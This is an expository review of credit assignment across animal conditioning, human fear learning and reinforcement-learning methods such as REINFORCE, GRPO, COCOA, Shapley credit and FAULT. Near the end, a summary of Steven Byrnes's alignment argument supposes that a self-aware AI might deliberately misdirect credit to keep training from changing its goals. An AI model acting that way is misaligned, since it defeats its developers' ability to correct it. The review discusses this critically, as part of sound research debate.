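Bruinsma, Petzschner and Nassar (2024), in *Perseverative Behavioral Sequences Aid Long-Term Credit Assignment*, studied people learning which activities relieved or worsened the pain of an avatar on a screen. On each trial, participants saw the avatar do one of four activities, predicted its pain and then saw the actual level. An activity could have a short-term effect S, a long-term effect L, or both, according to two equations:

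pain now = underlying pain + S

underlying pain on the next trial = underlying pain now + L

A short-term effect appears immediately and is gone by the next trial, whereas a long-term effect appears one trial later, when the avatar may already be doing something else, and then persists.

Half of the experiment's 300 participants chose the activities themselves. Those who repeated an activity several times in a row learned its long-term effects better and its short-term effects slightly worse. The other half saw sequences that the first half had chosen, and showed a similar pattern. This suggests that the order of the activities matters, and not just the kind of person who likes to repeat them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the researchers set the order, and participants failed to learn long-term effects without repetition.

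Even so, participants tended to blame a delayed change in pain on the current activity instead of the one before. This may be why repetition helped. Suppose each time the avatar gardens, its underlying pain rises by 5 from the next trial on. If it gardens once and then reads, the pain rises during the reading, so participants blame reading. If it gardens three times and then reads, the pain rises on the second, third and fourth trials, and participants correctly blame gardening for two of the three rises. They could therefore have learned the right answer while still blaming each change on the current activity.

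A version of temporal-difference learning with a memory of three steps best described the people who switched activities often. But none of the temporal-difference models could properly learn the long-term effects, because they treat the current activity as the situation, and a delayed rise in pain doesn't depend on which activity comes next. A model that compared possible tables of causes and effects better described the people who repeated activities, although it learned far more accurately than they did. The task showed someone else's pain as a number on a screen, so it's hard to know how far the results apply to people who are in pain themselves.

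### Does association need closeness in time?

Traces and accidental rewards both assume that an outcome mostly affects learning about recent events. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, rejects this. He argues that animals have no decaying traces, and that there is no window of time within which two events must fall for an animal to associate them. In his account, the brain keeps a record of events with their times and works out the rate at which outcomes occur. What matters is a cue's informativeness:

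informativeness = rate of the outcome during the cue / overall rate of the outcome in that setting

Suppose a rat has been in a chamber for six hours when a noise starts, and a shock follows one second later. The rate of shocks during the noise is 1 per second, and the overall rate is 1 per 21,600 seconds, so the informativeness is 21,600. From this single shock, Gallistel calculates odds of about 370 to 1 against a coincidence. A measure based only on the probability of a shock could not distinguish the noise from the chamber, because both were present when the shock occurred.

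Informativeness is a ratio of times, so multiplying all the intervals by ten leaves it unchanged. Gallistel reports that the number of outcomes an animal needs before it starts responding is roughly a constant divided by the informativeness minus 1. In one experiment, thirsty mice needed a median of 92 rewards when the informativeness was 60, and 8.5 when it was 600. Longer waits between trials made each trial much more effective, even though nothing happened during the waits.

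Gallistel and his colleague Shahan tested the claim with long delays. They first left rats in a chamber for a long time without food, then introduced a lever. A press brought food two minutes later in one experiment and 16 minutes later in another, and presses during the delay did nothing. Each rat had a partner that received food at the same times whatever it did. In most pairs, the rat whose press had produced the food pressed more often than its partner after the very first reward. With a decay of 0.9 per second, the trace of a press would have shrunk to about three millionths after two minutes, and to practically nothing after 16. (Rats also learn to avoid a taste that preceded illness by hours.)

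Gallistel's account also treats bystanders differently from a decaying trace. It divides the usual time between occurrences of an action by the time from the most recent one to the outcome, and gives more credit to actions with higher ratios. Suppose the child climbs the stool about once a week and did so ten minutes before the burn. The ratio is 10,080 minutes to 10, or about 1,000. If the child glances out of the window every two minutes, and last did so one minute before the burn, the ratio is only 2. The stool gets more credit, though a decaying trace would have favoured the glance. But a rare bystander can still mislead this learner. If a bird that visits once a week landed on the sill a minute before the burn, its ratio would be about 10,000.

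Gallistel also objects to how the Rescorla–Wagner rule explains Rescorla's results with rats. To apply the rule, one must divide the session into imaginary trials and count each trial without a shock as a failure. As the trials get shorter, the number of shocks stays the same but the number of failures grows without limit, so every learned strength falls to zero. Gallistel proposes instead that the brain solves simultaneous equations. In one, the rate of shocks during the tone equals the rate due to the tone plus the rate due to the chamber. A similar equation covers the whole session. The solution gives the tone all the credit when shocks occur only during tones, and none when shocks are equally frequent with and without the tone.

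*Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) accepts much of this criticism but not the whole alternative. To solve the equations, a learner must record how long every pair of cues has been present together. With 1,000 cues, that is about half a million pairs, and the learner must solve the equations again whenever its records change. The procedure also doesn't measure how uncertain its answers are after a short experience. Earlier derivations of the timing results relied on an assumption about the background rate that didn't follow from the theory.

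Gershman shows that a rule very like Rescorla and Wagner's can estimate the rates without any of those pairwise records. It uses the same shared prediction error, but the learning rate shrinks as the learner gains experience:

change in the estimated rate for a cue = prediction error / time observed

The main difference from the older theory is how the animal turns its estimates into behaviour. Under the usual reading of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, fear depends on the total prediction when the tone is on, and that total stays the same if the chamber takes over some of the tone's credit. In Gershman's version, an animal responds when the total rate with the cue is high enough relative to the background rate. If Rescorla's rats expect 0.4 shocks per interval with the tone and 0.1 without it, the ratio is 4. If they expect 0.4 either way, the ratio is 1 and the tone makes no difference.

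With this response rule, the number of outcomes needed again depends on the ratio of the intervals, not their absolute length. Gershman compared his version of the law with a slightly different one from Gallistel's group on three datasets. The statistics clearly favoured his version, although the two make very similar predictions.

Gershman concludes that closeness in time can't by itself predict how an animal responds. It may still affect what the animal learns. His rule updates a cue only while it is present, and his tests concern cues that last until the outcome, so the rule doesn't explain how a rat credits a lever press that ended 16 minutes earlier. The rat must keep some memory of the press until the food arrives, either a timestamped record or a trace that decays much more slowly than usual. The rats also had an easy problem, since the lever was the only new thing in a chamber where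 nothing had happened for a long time. Their success doesn't show that a rat could credit the same press if many other things had happened around it.

### One reward for the whole sequence

Many machine-learning methods make no attempt to say which step earned the reward. REINFORCE, a basic method for training a policy, makes every action in a rewarded sequence more likely. In its simplest form, with one reward at the end, each action gets the same credit:

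credit = R − b

where R is the reward for the sequence and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward to expect anyway. If an agent succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then b = 0.5. Every action in a successful attempt gets +0.5 and every action in a failed one gets −0.5.

An irrelevant action, such as humming, is as common in failures as in successes, so its credit averages zero. Undeserved credit would cancel over many attempts even without the baseline, but the baseline makes the effect of that credit on the policy less erratic. In any finite sample, though, some credit is left over. The average credit typically differs from zero by about 0.25 after four attempts with humming, 0.05 after 100, and 0.005 after 10,000. If only one step in a 30-step sequence matters, the other 29 all add this kind of noise.

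Discounting reduces the noise by giving less credit to actions taken long before the reward. *Would I have gotten that reward?*, by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, describes it as a rule of thumb that credits actions for their closeness to the reward. Like a trace, discounting has the drawback of suppressing credit to early causes along with the noise.

Developers also use whole-sequence rewards to train language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every step in those two gets a credit of about +1.7, and every step in the other six gets about −0.6. An unhelpful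 step in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the task.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, none differs from the average, so no step gets any credit. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 59–64% of groups in early training runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Developers can also reward individual steps, for example for using a tool only when it is needed, but then they have to decide what counts as a good step.

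People may also credit every action equally when they can't tell which one mattered. In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez gave people a grid navigation task with delayed feedback and compared their performance with that of several models. A model that credited every decision equally matched people more closely than models that used temporal-difference learning or favoured recent decisions. The temporal-difference models learned more slowly at first but eventually did better than people, who explored less. None of the models fully explained how people learned, partly because people brought their own strategies to the task.

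### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Another approach is to ask whether the reward would have come anyway. Hindsight credit assignment does this by looking back from a later situation. Suppose an agent in situation s chooses action a with probability π(a | s), and later reaches a situation s′. The method calculates

p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

The numerator is the probability that the agent had chosen a, given that it ended up in s′. If the ratio is above 1, the action made s′ more likely. If it is 1, reaching s′ provides no evidence about whether the agent chose a, so choosing a made no difference to the chance of getting there.

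Meulemans and colleagues developed a version called COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), which looks back from the reward instead of the later situation. The weight for an action is

w = p(reward | s, a) / p(reward | s) − 1

Suppose an agent picks up a key on half its attempts. It gets a reward behind a locked door with probability 0.8 if it took the key and 0.2 if it didn't, or 0.5 overall. An action's weight is the probability of reward given that action, divided by the overall probability of reward, minus 1. Taking the key has a weight of 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6, and leaving it has 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6. If the agent also walks through mud on half its attempts, and the reward is equally likely either way, walking through the mud has a weight of 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The formula doesn't include the number of steps between an action and the reward, so picking up a key ten steps before the reward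 can have more weight than walking through mud one step before it.

The agent can learn the weights from its own experience by training a model to predict, from a later reward, which action the agent took. In the example, the agent took the key in 80% of the rewarded attempts, and its usual rate was 50%, so the weight is again 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6. This comparison works much like an experiment because the agent's own policy chose the action, partly at random, based on what the agent could observe. If the agent learned from someone else's actions, a hidden confounder could influence both the action and the reward, and the weight could be wrong however much data the agent had.

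#### Why crediting future situations goes wrong

Looking back from a situation instead of a reward can make irrelevant actions seem important. If the agent reaches the reward with muddy boots, it must have walked through the mud, so the probability that it did so, given that situation, is 1. Dividing by 0.5 and subtracting 1 gives the mud a weight of 1, the same as the key in the agent's hand, even though walking through the mud wasn't necessary for getting the reward.

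In other attempts the agent gets the reward with clean boots, and the mud then has a weight of −1. These errors cancel on average, so the method isn't biased towards mud, but each attempt pushes the policy in a misleading direction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, hindsight credit is identical to REINFORCE. Many realistic environments come close to this, because a camera image or a long history reveals much of what the agent did. Such detail makes credit harder to assign, even though the agent needs it to choose its actions well.

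The researchers checked this in a branching environment where they could control how often different actions led to the same situation. When the situations never overlapped, hindsight credit was as noisy as REINFORCE, and it became less noisy as the overlap increased. In a task where the agent had to pick up a key and later open a door, COCOA still performed well as the distance between key and door grew, while hindsight credit and the other methods got worse.

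COCOA's average is correct only if the weights are correct and the description of the outcome contains everything that predicts the reward. Using the size of the reward as the description meets the second condition, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it gives the least noise in a simplified setting. But if an apple and a treasure chest are both worth 1 point, the agent can't tell from the points which one an action led to. In such tasks, Meulemans and colleagues instead describe the outcome by the object that gave the reward.

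### Sharing the credit for a single attempt

COCOA compares an action with its alternatives, averaged over everything that might happen next. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) instead ask how much each action contributed to the outcome of a particular attempt. In their example, an agent first chooses between two branches. In the "skill" branch, the right final action earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing. In the "luck" branch, the agent earns 1 point or nothing depending on a coin toss, whatever its final action.

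If the agent chooses at random, both branches yield 0.5 on average, so COCOA's weight for the first choice is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0 in either branch. But if the agent enters the skill branch and then chooses correctly, the first choice also contributed, because the other branch would have given it only an even chance of the point. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs gave the first choice more credit after a success by skill than after a success by luck.

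The method compares the reward the agent received with the reward it would have got if some of its actions in an attempt had been replaced with ones drawn from a baseline policy, usually its current policy. For any set Z of replaced actions, f(Z) is the first reward minus the second. But testing each action alone can count the same reward twice. If a reward requires both picking up a key and opening a door, undoing either action loses the whole reward.

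Li and colleagues avoid this with the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players should divide the winnings of a cooperative game. It considers every order in which the actions could be replaced, finds how much f changes at the moment a given action is replaced, and averages over all the orders. For an attempt with T actions, the formula is

φ(a) = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(Z with a) − f(Z) ]

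where the sum covers every set Z that leaves out a, and |Z| is the number of actions in Z.

In a two-step version of the skill branch, the agent received 1 point. If it redraws only the first choice, its expected score is 0.75, since half the time it stays in the skill branch and keeps the point. If it redraws only the last choice, or both, its expected score is 0.5. Redrawing the first choice lowers the expected score by 0.25 if done before redrawing the last and by nothing if done after, for an average of 0.125. Redrawing the last choice lowers it by 0.5 if done before redrawing the first and by 0.25 if done after, for an average of 0.375.

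Four axioms together single out this division. The shares must add up to the total, here 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5. Actions that contribute equally must get equal shares, and an action that never makes a difference must get nothing. Finally, if the total is the sum of two separate rewards, an action's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of each. Li and colleagues add four requirements for assigning credit to causes, and prove that their method meets them:

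- An action that didn't cause the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did cause it gets some.
- An action gets more credit when the baseline it is compared with is more probable.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The method must assume something about luck to work out what would have happened. If the agent reaches the same situation and takes the same action in an imagined attempt as in the real one, the method reuses the real result. Otherwise it draws a new result. So if the agent wins a coin toss and the method replaces the agent's last action, the coin may land differently in the imagined attempt. The action therefore gets positive credit after a win and negative credit after a loss, and its average credit is zero.

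One could also assume that the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent did. No record of real attempts can distinguish these two assumptions, because each attempt shows only one action and one result. Li and colleagues argue that their assumption places no restriction on the environment and leaves the best policy unchanged. This justifies using the assumption for training, but not treating the credit for a single lucky attempt as a fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

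The calculation could also take a lot of computing, since an attempt with 30 actions has about a billion sets of actions to replace. Li and colleagues sample the sets and simulate what would follow, so their estimate approaches the right answer as they add samples. In tests against about nine other methods, theirs learned from fewer attempts on the skill-and-luck task and on a "combination lock" task that requires a long series of correct choices. Some of the others never learned these tasks. But the gain depended partly on replaying the most important parts of past attempts, and the three test environments were small enough to list every situation in a table.

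### An agent that diagnoses its own mistakes

A language-model agent can describe its mistakes in words, which gives it another way to find the step that went wrong. FAULT, the method in *My FAULT*, uses these descriptions to assign credit. First, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads some attempts and lists the errors in each, giving the type of error, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step. The researchers discard reports whose quotations don't match the step and train the agent to write the rest. The agent then diagnoses its own attempts, knowing whether each succeeded.

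Once errors have been diagnosed, FAULT estimates a weight for how much each kind matters. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and finds which errors are associated with failure when the other kinds are held fixed. Each attempt then gets a penalty, capped so that every successful attempt stays ahead of every failed one. FAULT divides the penalty among the faulty steps in proportion to their weights. If an attempt has two errors, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the step with the first error gets two-thirds of the penalty and the other step gets one-third. The penalties can distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail.

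On ALFWorld, 95% of groups of attempts gave the agent something to learn from under FAULT, compared with 41% under GRPO and 72% under GiGPO, a variant that compares steps taken in similar situations. To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had another language model mark the decisive error in each failed attempt. They scored each method by one divided by the rank it gave that step, so a method that always ranked it first would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. Because the judge was a language model, these scores measure agreement with its diagnosis, not with a test of what caused the failure.

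The larger of the two agents in the study completed 91% of unseen ALFWorld tasks after training with FAULT, and 49.3% after ordinary training with GRPO. Much of that difference came from the initial lessons in diagnosis, since an agent that had those lessons and then trained with GRPO reached 71.6%. On much shorter, search-based question-answering tasks, the same lessons followed by GRPO scored slightly higher than FAULT, at 45.7 against 43.8. Locating the faulty step seems to help most when a task has many steps.

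The penalties FAULT assigns are still based on correlations. Suppose an agent gets lost early in a task, for a reason missing from the error reports, and then starts repeating itself. Repetition will correlate with failure, so FAULT will give it a large penalty, even though the attempt had already gone wrong. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for the task's difficulty, but not for a hidden mistake within an attempt. Checking the quotation confirms that the agent did what the report describes, but not that acting differently would have saved the attempt. Testing that would require returning to the step, changing the action and rerunning the rest of the task.

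## Which features a learner can credit and which it favours

The learning rules described so far give a cue more credit for being noticeable, recent or informative, but none for being the right kind of cue for the outcome, such as a taste when the outcome is sickness. Many psychologists once thought that animals learned this way too. According to a Macmillan textbook, Gregory Kimble claimed in 1956 that experimenters could condition almost any response to any stimulus that an organism can perceive. If he was right, a rat that falls ill should link its illness to the colour of the walls as readily as to its food.

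### Taste and sickness, light and shock

John Garcia found evidence against this view while studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) recounts that the radiation seemed to do little except make the rats drink less. They drank less only in the radiation chamber, where the water bottles were plastic, and not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

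In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) paired two kinds of cue with two kinds of outcome. Rats licked saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Afterwards the experimenters made some of the rats sick, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

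The reversal rules out some simple explanations. If the sick rats had been the only group, one could say that the taste was easier to notice and overshadowed the other cues. But an easily noticed taste should also have come out ahead when the outcome was a shock. The same problem arises for the version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule in which the learning rate is one factor for the cue multiplied by another for the outcome. If taste has the higher rate for sickness, its cue factor must be larger, and it will have the higher rate for shock as well. To produce a reversal, the rule needs a separate rate for each pair of cue and outcome, for example:

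| Cue | Learning rate for sickness | Learning rate for shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Light and noise | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If the cues start at zero and always appear together, taste gets 89% (0.40/0.45) of the credit for sickness but 11% of the credit for a shock.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. The rats again linked taste to sickness, and they linked size to shock.

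Neither experiment had a control group, which left room for another explanation. In 1976 Rescorla and Holland suggested that shock might make rats more sensitive to sights and sounds in general, and that sickness might make them more sensitive to tastes, regardless of what had preceded the shock or sickness. Domjan and his student Miller found that such an effect exists but doesn't last. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They avoided unfamiliar saccharin 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not after six hours.

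Miller and Domjan then gave every trained rat both a shock and a lithium injection, which causes sickness. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and one of the two outcomes followed. The next day it received the other outcome without either cue. On the sixth day, rats that had received the light before a shock, or the taste before sickness, almost completely stopped drinking when the cue was present. Rats with the other two pairings showed no sign of learning. All the rats had experienced both outcomes, so a general sensitivity can't explain the difference.

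The rats' other behaviour fitted this pattern. In a later experiment by Miller, rats froze at a noise that had preceded a shock. Rats that had been sick after tasting saccharin gaped and wiped their chins when he put it in their mouths again.

Adult rats could have learned the bias from experience, since meals affect the stomach more often than lights do. Domjan's laboratory therefore tested one-day-old pups, using taste and the feel of a cardboard floor as cues. The pups linked taste to sickness and texture to shock, which Domjan takes as evidence of a strong genetic basis.

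By his count, fewer than a dozen papers contain the full comparison of two cues with two outcomes, and he and his colleagues wrote five of them. That is a small literature for such a well-known effect, although the later experiments have good controls. Rats have also learned, under quite different conditions, to avoid a taste that preceded a shock, so the bias makes some links harder to learn but not impossible.

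### When the sickness comes hours later

Rats can learn to avoid a taste when sickness follows four to six hours later. Domjan reports that nobody has found learning over such long delays with other kinds of cue and outcome. Gallistel describes rats that connected a lever press with food that came 16 minutes later, a much shorter delay.

Favouring tastes may help a rat link an illness to food it ate hours earlier. In five hours the rat sees and hears many things, but it may taste only one that is new. If it considers only tastes, the food it ate at noon can still be the most recent candidate when it falls ill at five o'clock. Revusky proposed an explanation of this kind in 1977, arguing that rats can learn over long delays because the sights and sounds in between don't compete with the taste for credit.

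The one-day-old pups already linked taste to sickness selectively, but only when the injection came immediately after the taste. A delay of 30 minutes prevented the learning. Besides this selectivity, a learner needs a memory of the taste that lasts until the sickness begins. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a possible mechanism in the insular cortex, a brain region that processes taste, where neurons stay chemically marked for several hours after they fire.

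The bias towards blaming sickness on taste leads to a mistake when the sickness has another cause. This was always the case in Garcia's experiments, where radiation or lithium made the rats ill and the saccharin was harmless. Saccharin was a spurious cue, but blaming it would have been a sensible guess for an animal that knew nothing about radiation.

People can make the same mistake. A child who eats mushrooms at a restaurant and then gets carsick on a winding road home may afterwards hate mushrooms, even though the bends in the road came much closer in time to the nausea. Another textbook from Macmillan describes a man, Tom, who fell ill after eating spaghetti. Afterwards the sauce made him feel sick, but the restaurant, the tablecloth and the people he had eaten with did not.

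### Snakes, flowers and fear

The psychologist Martin Seligman extended the idea to human fears, arguing that evolution has prepared animals to learn certain associations. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* summarises his view as predicting that people should form these associations faster and lose them more slowly, and that telling them there is no danger should have little effect.

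Snakes and spiders are the usual examples. According to *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, venomous ones threatened our ancestors, who lived alongside them for 40 to 60 million years. Between 1% and 5% of people have a clinical fear of them, and more than a third strongly dislike them, although they now pose little threat. These figures fit Seligman's theory but don't test it, because people also grow up hearing warnings and stories about snakes.

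From the 1970s, the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues tested the theory with pictures and mild electric shocks. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes the usual procedure. Participants see pictures of snakes and spiders, and of flowers and mushrooms, and a shock follows some of the pictures. The experimenters measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, and subtract the response to pictures not followed by a shock from the response to pictures that are.

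Comparing two pictures of frightening animals in this way largely cancels out any dislike of such animals that the participant already had, so the remaining difference is mostly the effect of the shocks. The experimenters then stop the shocks but keep showing the pictures to see how quickly the difference disappears. Öhman's group reported that it lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms. Soares and Öhman found larger differences for the animals even in people who didn't particularly fear them.

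The subtraction matters because a cue can have a high value from the start without being easier to learn about. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* reports that infants' pupils widen in response to snakes and spiders, which it treats as a sign of increased arousal. These animals may attract attention or alarm people a little before any learning. The result doesn't by itself show that a shock or a bite would teach an infant more about a snake than about a flower.

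In experiments published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka avoided the problem of earlier warnings by testing rhesus monkeys. They showed them videos of other monkeys reacting to a toy snake and to artificial flowers. In one version, the monkey on the screen appeared afraid of the snake and calm near the flowers. They edited another version so that the monkey appeared afraid of the flowers and calm near the snake. Monkeys that watched the first version became afraid of snakes, and those that watched the second became afraid of neither object.

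In a separate experiment, monkeys learned to use the filmed flowers as a signal for food about as quickly as the filmed snakes. The difference between the groups therefore seems to be specific to fear, rather than a result of the second group not noticing the flowers.

Öhman and Mineka's *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001) explained such results by proposing an evolved "fear module" in the brain, centred on the amygdala. They argued that threats from our evolutionary past activate it most readily, and that it works automatically and is hard to control consciously.

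#### How large is the effect in people?

In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether people's responses to pictures of snakes and spiders are slower to disappear. Only 10 of the 27 tests showed a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suggested that journals' preference for positive results might explain the early successes.

Del Giudice objected in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results ignores the size of the studies. If an effect is real but small, most small studies will miss it. He also removed one study that hadn't run the relevant test and reclassified another as a success, which made the count 11 successes out of 26.

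He estimated that the kind of picture accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in responses that other factors did not explain. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the estimate fell to 1.2%. An experiment would need between 100 and 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, depending on how closely a person's responses to the two pictures are related. The typical study had 54 participants, which gave it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect.

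Del Giudice also looked at the p-values of the significant results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Without an effect, the values below the usual threshold of 0.05 should be spread evenly, whereas a real effect produces more very small ones. The published values were mostly very small, so he concluded that selective reporting couldn't explain all of the successes. But removing just two of the results cut the estimated average chance of detecting the effect from 71% to 31%.

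His table also shows that all eight usable tests published between 1975 and 1981 were significant, but only three of the 18 published from 1986 onwards were. If the effect didn't exist, about one of those 18 should have been significant by chance. If it existed and each study had a 27% chance of detecting it, about five should have been. Three is between the two, so the later studies alone can't show whether the effect exists.

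Del Giudice seems right that the data tentatively support slower extinction for snakes and spiders, but that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias. The monkeys showed a much clearer difference, but they learned by watching other monkeys, so we can't infer from their results how strongly the bias affects a person who receives a shock.

Even if such a bias exists, it doesn't make fear of snakes inevitable. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compared snake experts, firefighters and students, and found that people with more experience of snakes reported less fear of them, even if they had been bitten. This suggests that harmless encounters protect people against later fear. But people who are afraid of snakes rarely choose to work with them, so the lack of fear may have come first.

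### What is mistaken about fearing the picture

If a shock follows every showing of the snake picture and never comes at any other time, the contingency is 1 − 0 = 1. The picture is then an excellent predictor of shocks, so a participant who sweats at it during the shock phase hasn't made a mistake. A flower picture paired with shocks in the same way would predict them just as well.

A participant who learns in the laboratory to fear a picture paired with shocks would be mistaken to fear the same picture in a magazine, where there are no electrodes and no shock will follow. That learner has credited the picture alone instead of the picture together with the laboratory equipment. Mark Twain's cat made a similar mistake when it avoided cold stoves after sitting on a hot one, because it credited the stove and left out the heat.

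The experimenter's schedule is a confounder because it determines both when the picture appears and when the shock comes. Destroying the picture wouldn't stop the shocks, so treating the picture itself as dangerous would be another mistake. A participant can use the picture to predict the shock without believing that it causes the shock, and skin conductance can't show whether they hold that causal belief.

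It is harder to say whether a fear that lasts after the shocks stop is mistaken. By then the snake and flower pictures have the same record of shocks, so nothing in the laboratory justifies fearing the snake for longer. The extra fear must come from a bias the participant brought along, but that bias may suit real snakes. Suppose a dangerous snake bites in 1 of every 100 encounters. Ten encounters will pass without a bite about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so ten safe encounters are weak evidence that the snake is harmless. If a picture has come with a shock every time, a single showing without one is much stronger evidence that something has changed.

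### Credit can go only to what the learner represents

The rats and monkeys could perceive all the cues, and favoured some of them. But a learner may fail to represent a cue at all, and then it can't credit that cue. If it represents two cues in the same way, anything it learns about one will also apply to the other.

Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, studied how well people keep such cues apart. Twenty-eight people played two games in a brain scanner. In one, they could invest up to $10 with one of four partners, whose faces they saw. The investment was worth four times as much to the partner, who returned up to half of the new total. One partner always returned more than the participant had invested, one always returned less, and the other two came out about even on average. The other game had the same payouts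 but used four slot machines of different colours. (The partners were really photographs, and the researchers had chosen the rates of return in advance.)

What each partner or machine paid was independent of what the others paid, so a learner with perfect credit assignment would have kept the four records separate. With the slot machines, people tended to invest more after a good result even when the next machine was a different one, but they didn't do this with the partners. They also invested more with the best partner than with the best machine ($7.12 against $6.43), and less with the worst partner than with the worst machine ($1.71 against $2.71).

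Lamba and colleagues fitted a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule with an added parameter for how precisely people assign credit. At 1, a prediction error changes only the value of the partner or machine that produced it. At 0, it changes all four values together. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for slot machines. Credit was less precise after losses than after gains, so a bad result from one machine was especially likely to put people off the others. The researchers compare this with how people who learn to fear one thing often come to fear similar things, as if out of caution.

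The brain scans suggest a reason for the differences. The researchers checked whether each partner or machine produced its own consistent pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain used in planning and decisions. People with more distinct and consistent patterns assigned credit more precisely and earned more money. Their brain activity when they saw a result was also more similar to their activity the next time they chose with the same partner or machine.

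The strength of the brain's prediction-error signals didn't differ between the two games. This fits the idea that the size of an error is separate from which cue the learner links it to. People seem to have been about as surprised by the slot machines as by the partners, but less precise in linking that surprise to a particular machine.

The scans show only a correlation, however. Distinct patterns might make credit assignment more precise, or closer attention might improve both. Lamba and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people with damage to part of the orbitofrontal cortex more often credit rewards to irrelevant causes, which gives some support to the first explanation. The study also didn't match the faces and machines for visual complexity, so some of the difference could come from faces being easier to tell apart than coloured machines. However, the same group previously found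 faster learning about people even when the images were matched.

#### When the world-model names the wrong cause

In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes makes a related argument about a possible future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would have a world-model, which is a learned set of concepts for understanding and predicting what happens, and a separate value function that judges plans made out of those concepts.

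When the victim mistakes Tessa for her twin, Jessa, the world-model identifies Jessa as the cause of the punch, and the value function lowers Jessa's value. A harder punch would produce a larger prediction error and make the victim fear Jessa more. To correct the mistake, the victim would have to find out who threw the punch.

A world-model may also lack a suitable concept. If the victim doesn't know that Tessa has a twin, a single concept covers both women, and the victim will fear both. Byrnes points out that an AI has no concepts at the start of training, so its value function can't yet credit the right one. Later, it may still lack any concept that closely matches what its reward depends on.

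Better concepts can also cause problems. Byrnes gives the example of an AI whose goal is to do what a particular person wants. At first it assumes the person has one consistent set of wishes, but it later learns that people want contradictory things, and different things in different situations. The value it had attached to the simple concept now has to attach to something in the more complicated picture, and he argues that it isn't obvious what. A sufficiently self-aware AI might even misdirect credit deliberately, for example to stop training from changing its goals.

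Byrnes argues for these claims but reports no experiment, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI he describes. His basic point needs little evidence, because a learning rule that updates the values of a set of concepts can't change the value of anything outside it. It is much less certain how often a capable AI would lack the right concept, or how long it would take to acquire one. The study by Lamba and colleagues shows that people spread credit among things they could in principle tell apart, but it doesn't test what happens when someone has misidentified the cause or has no concept for it.

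Byrnes also limits the argument to AI that learns in this brain-like way. In the revised text he says that today's chatbots get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, so their apparently sensible behaviour is weak evidence about the systems he is worried about. By the same reasoning, we can't conclude from his argument that chatbots will make this mistake.

### What a bias gains and what it costs

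A bias towards certain cues helps a learner when the bias matches how the world works. Suppose a rat falls ill once after encountering a new taste, light, noise, smell and place, and exactly one of the five caused the illness. A rat with no bias gives each a probability of 20%. A biased rat gives 80% to the taste and 5% to each of the others. If food causes 80% of such illnesses, the biased rat's best guess is right 80% of the time, while an unbiased rat that picks a cue at random is right 20% of the time.

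If food causes only 5% of illnesses, perhaps because the rat lives in a radiation laboratory, the biased rat is right only 5% of the time when it blames food, which is worse than guessing at random. It is also slower to change its mind. Suppose a harmful food causes sickness half the time, and the rat eats the suspect food again without any of the other four cues. Each time it stays well, the odds that the food was to blame halve. After four such meals, the unbiased rat puts the probability at about 1.5%, but the biased rat still puts it at 20%.

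A bias can be useful even when it is usually wrong, if missing a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm. If a rat loses 1 unit of nutrition by avoiding a food and 100 by eating a poisonous one, avoidance is the better choice whenever the chance that the food is poisonous is above 1%. The rat may reject many harmless foods and still do better than one that waits for proof.

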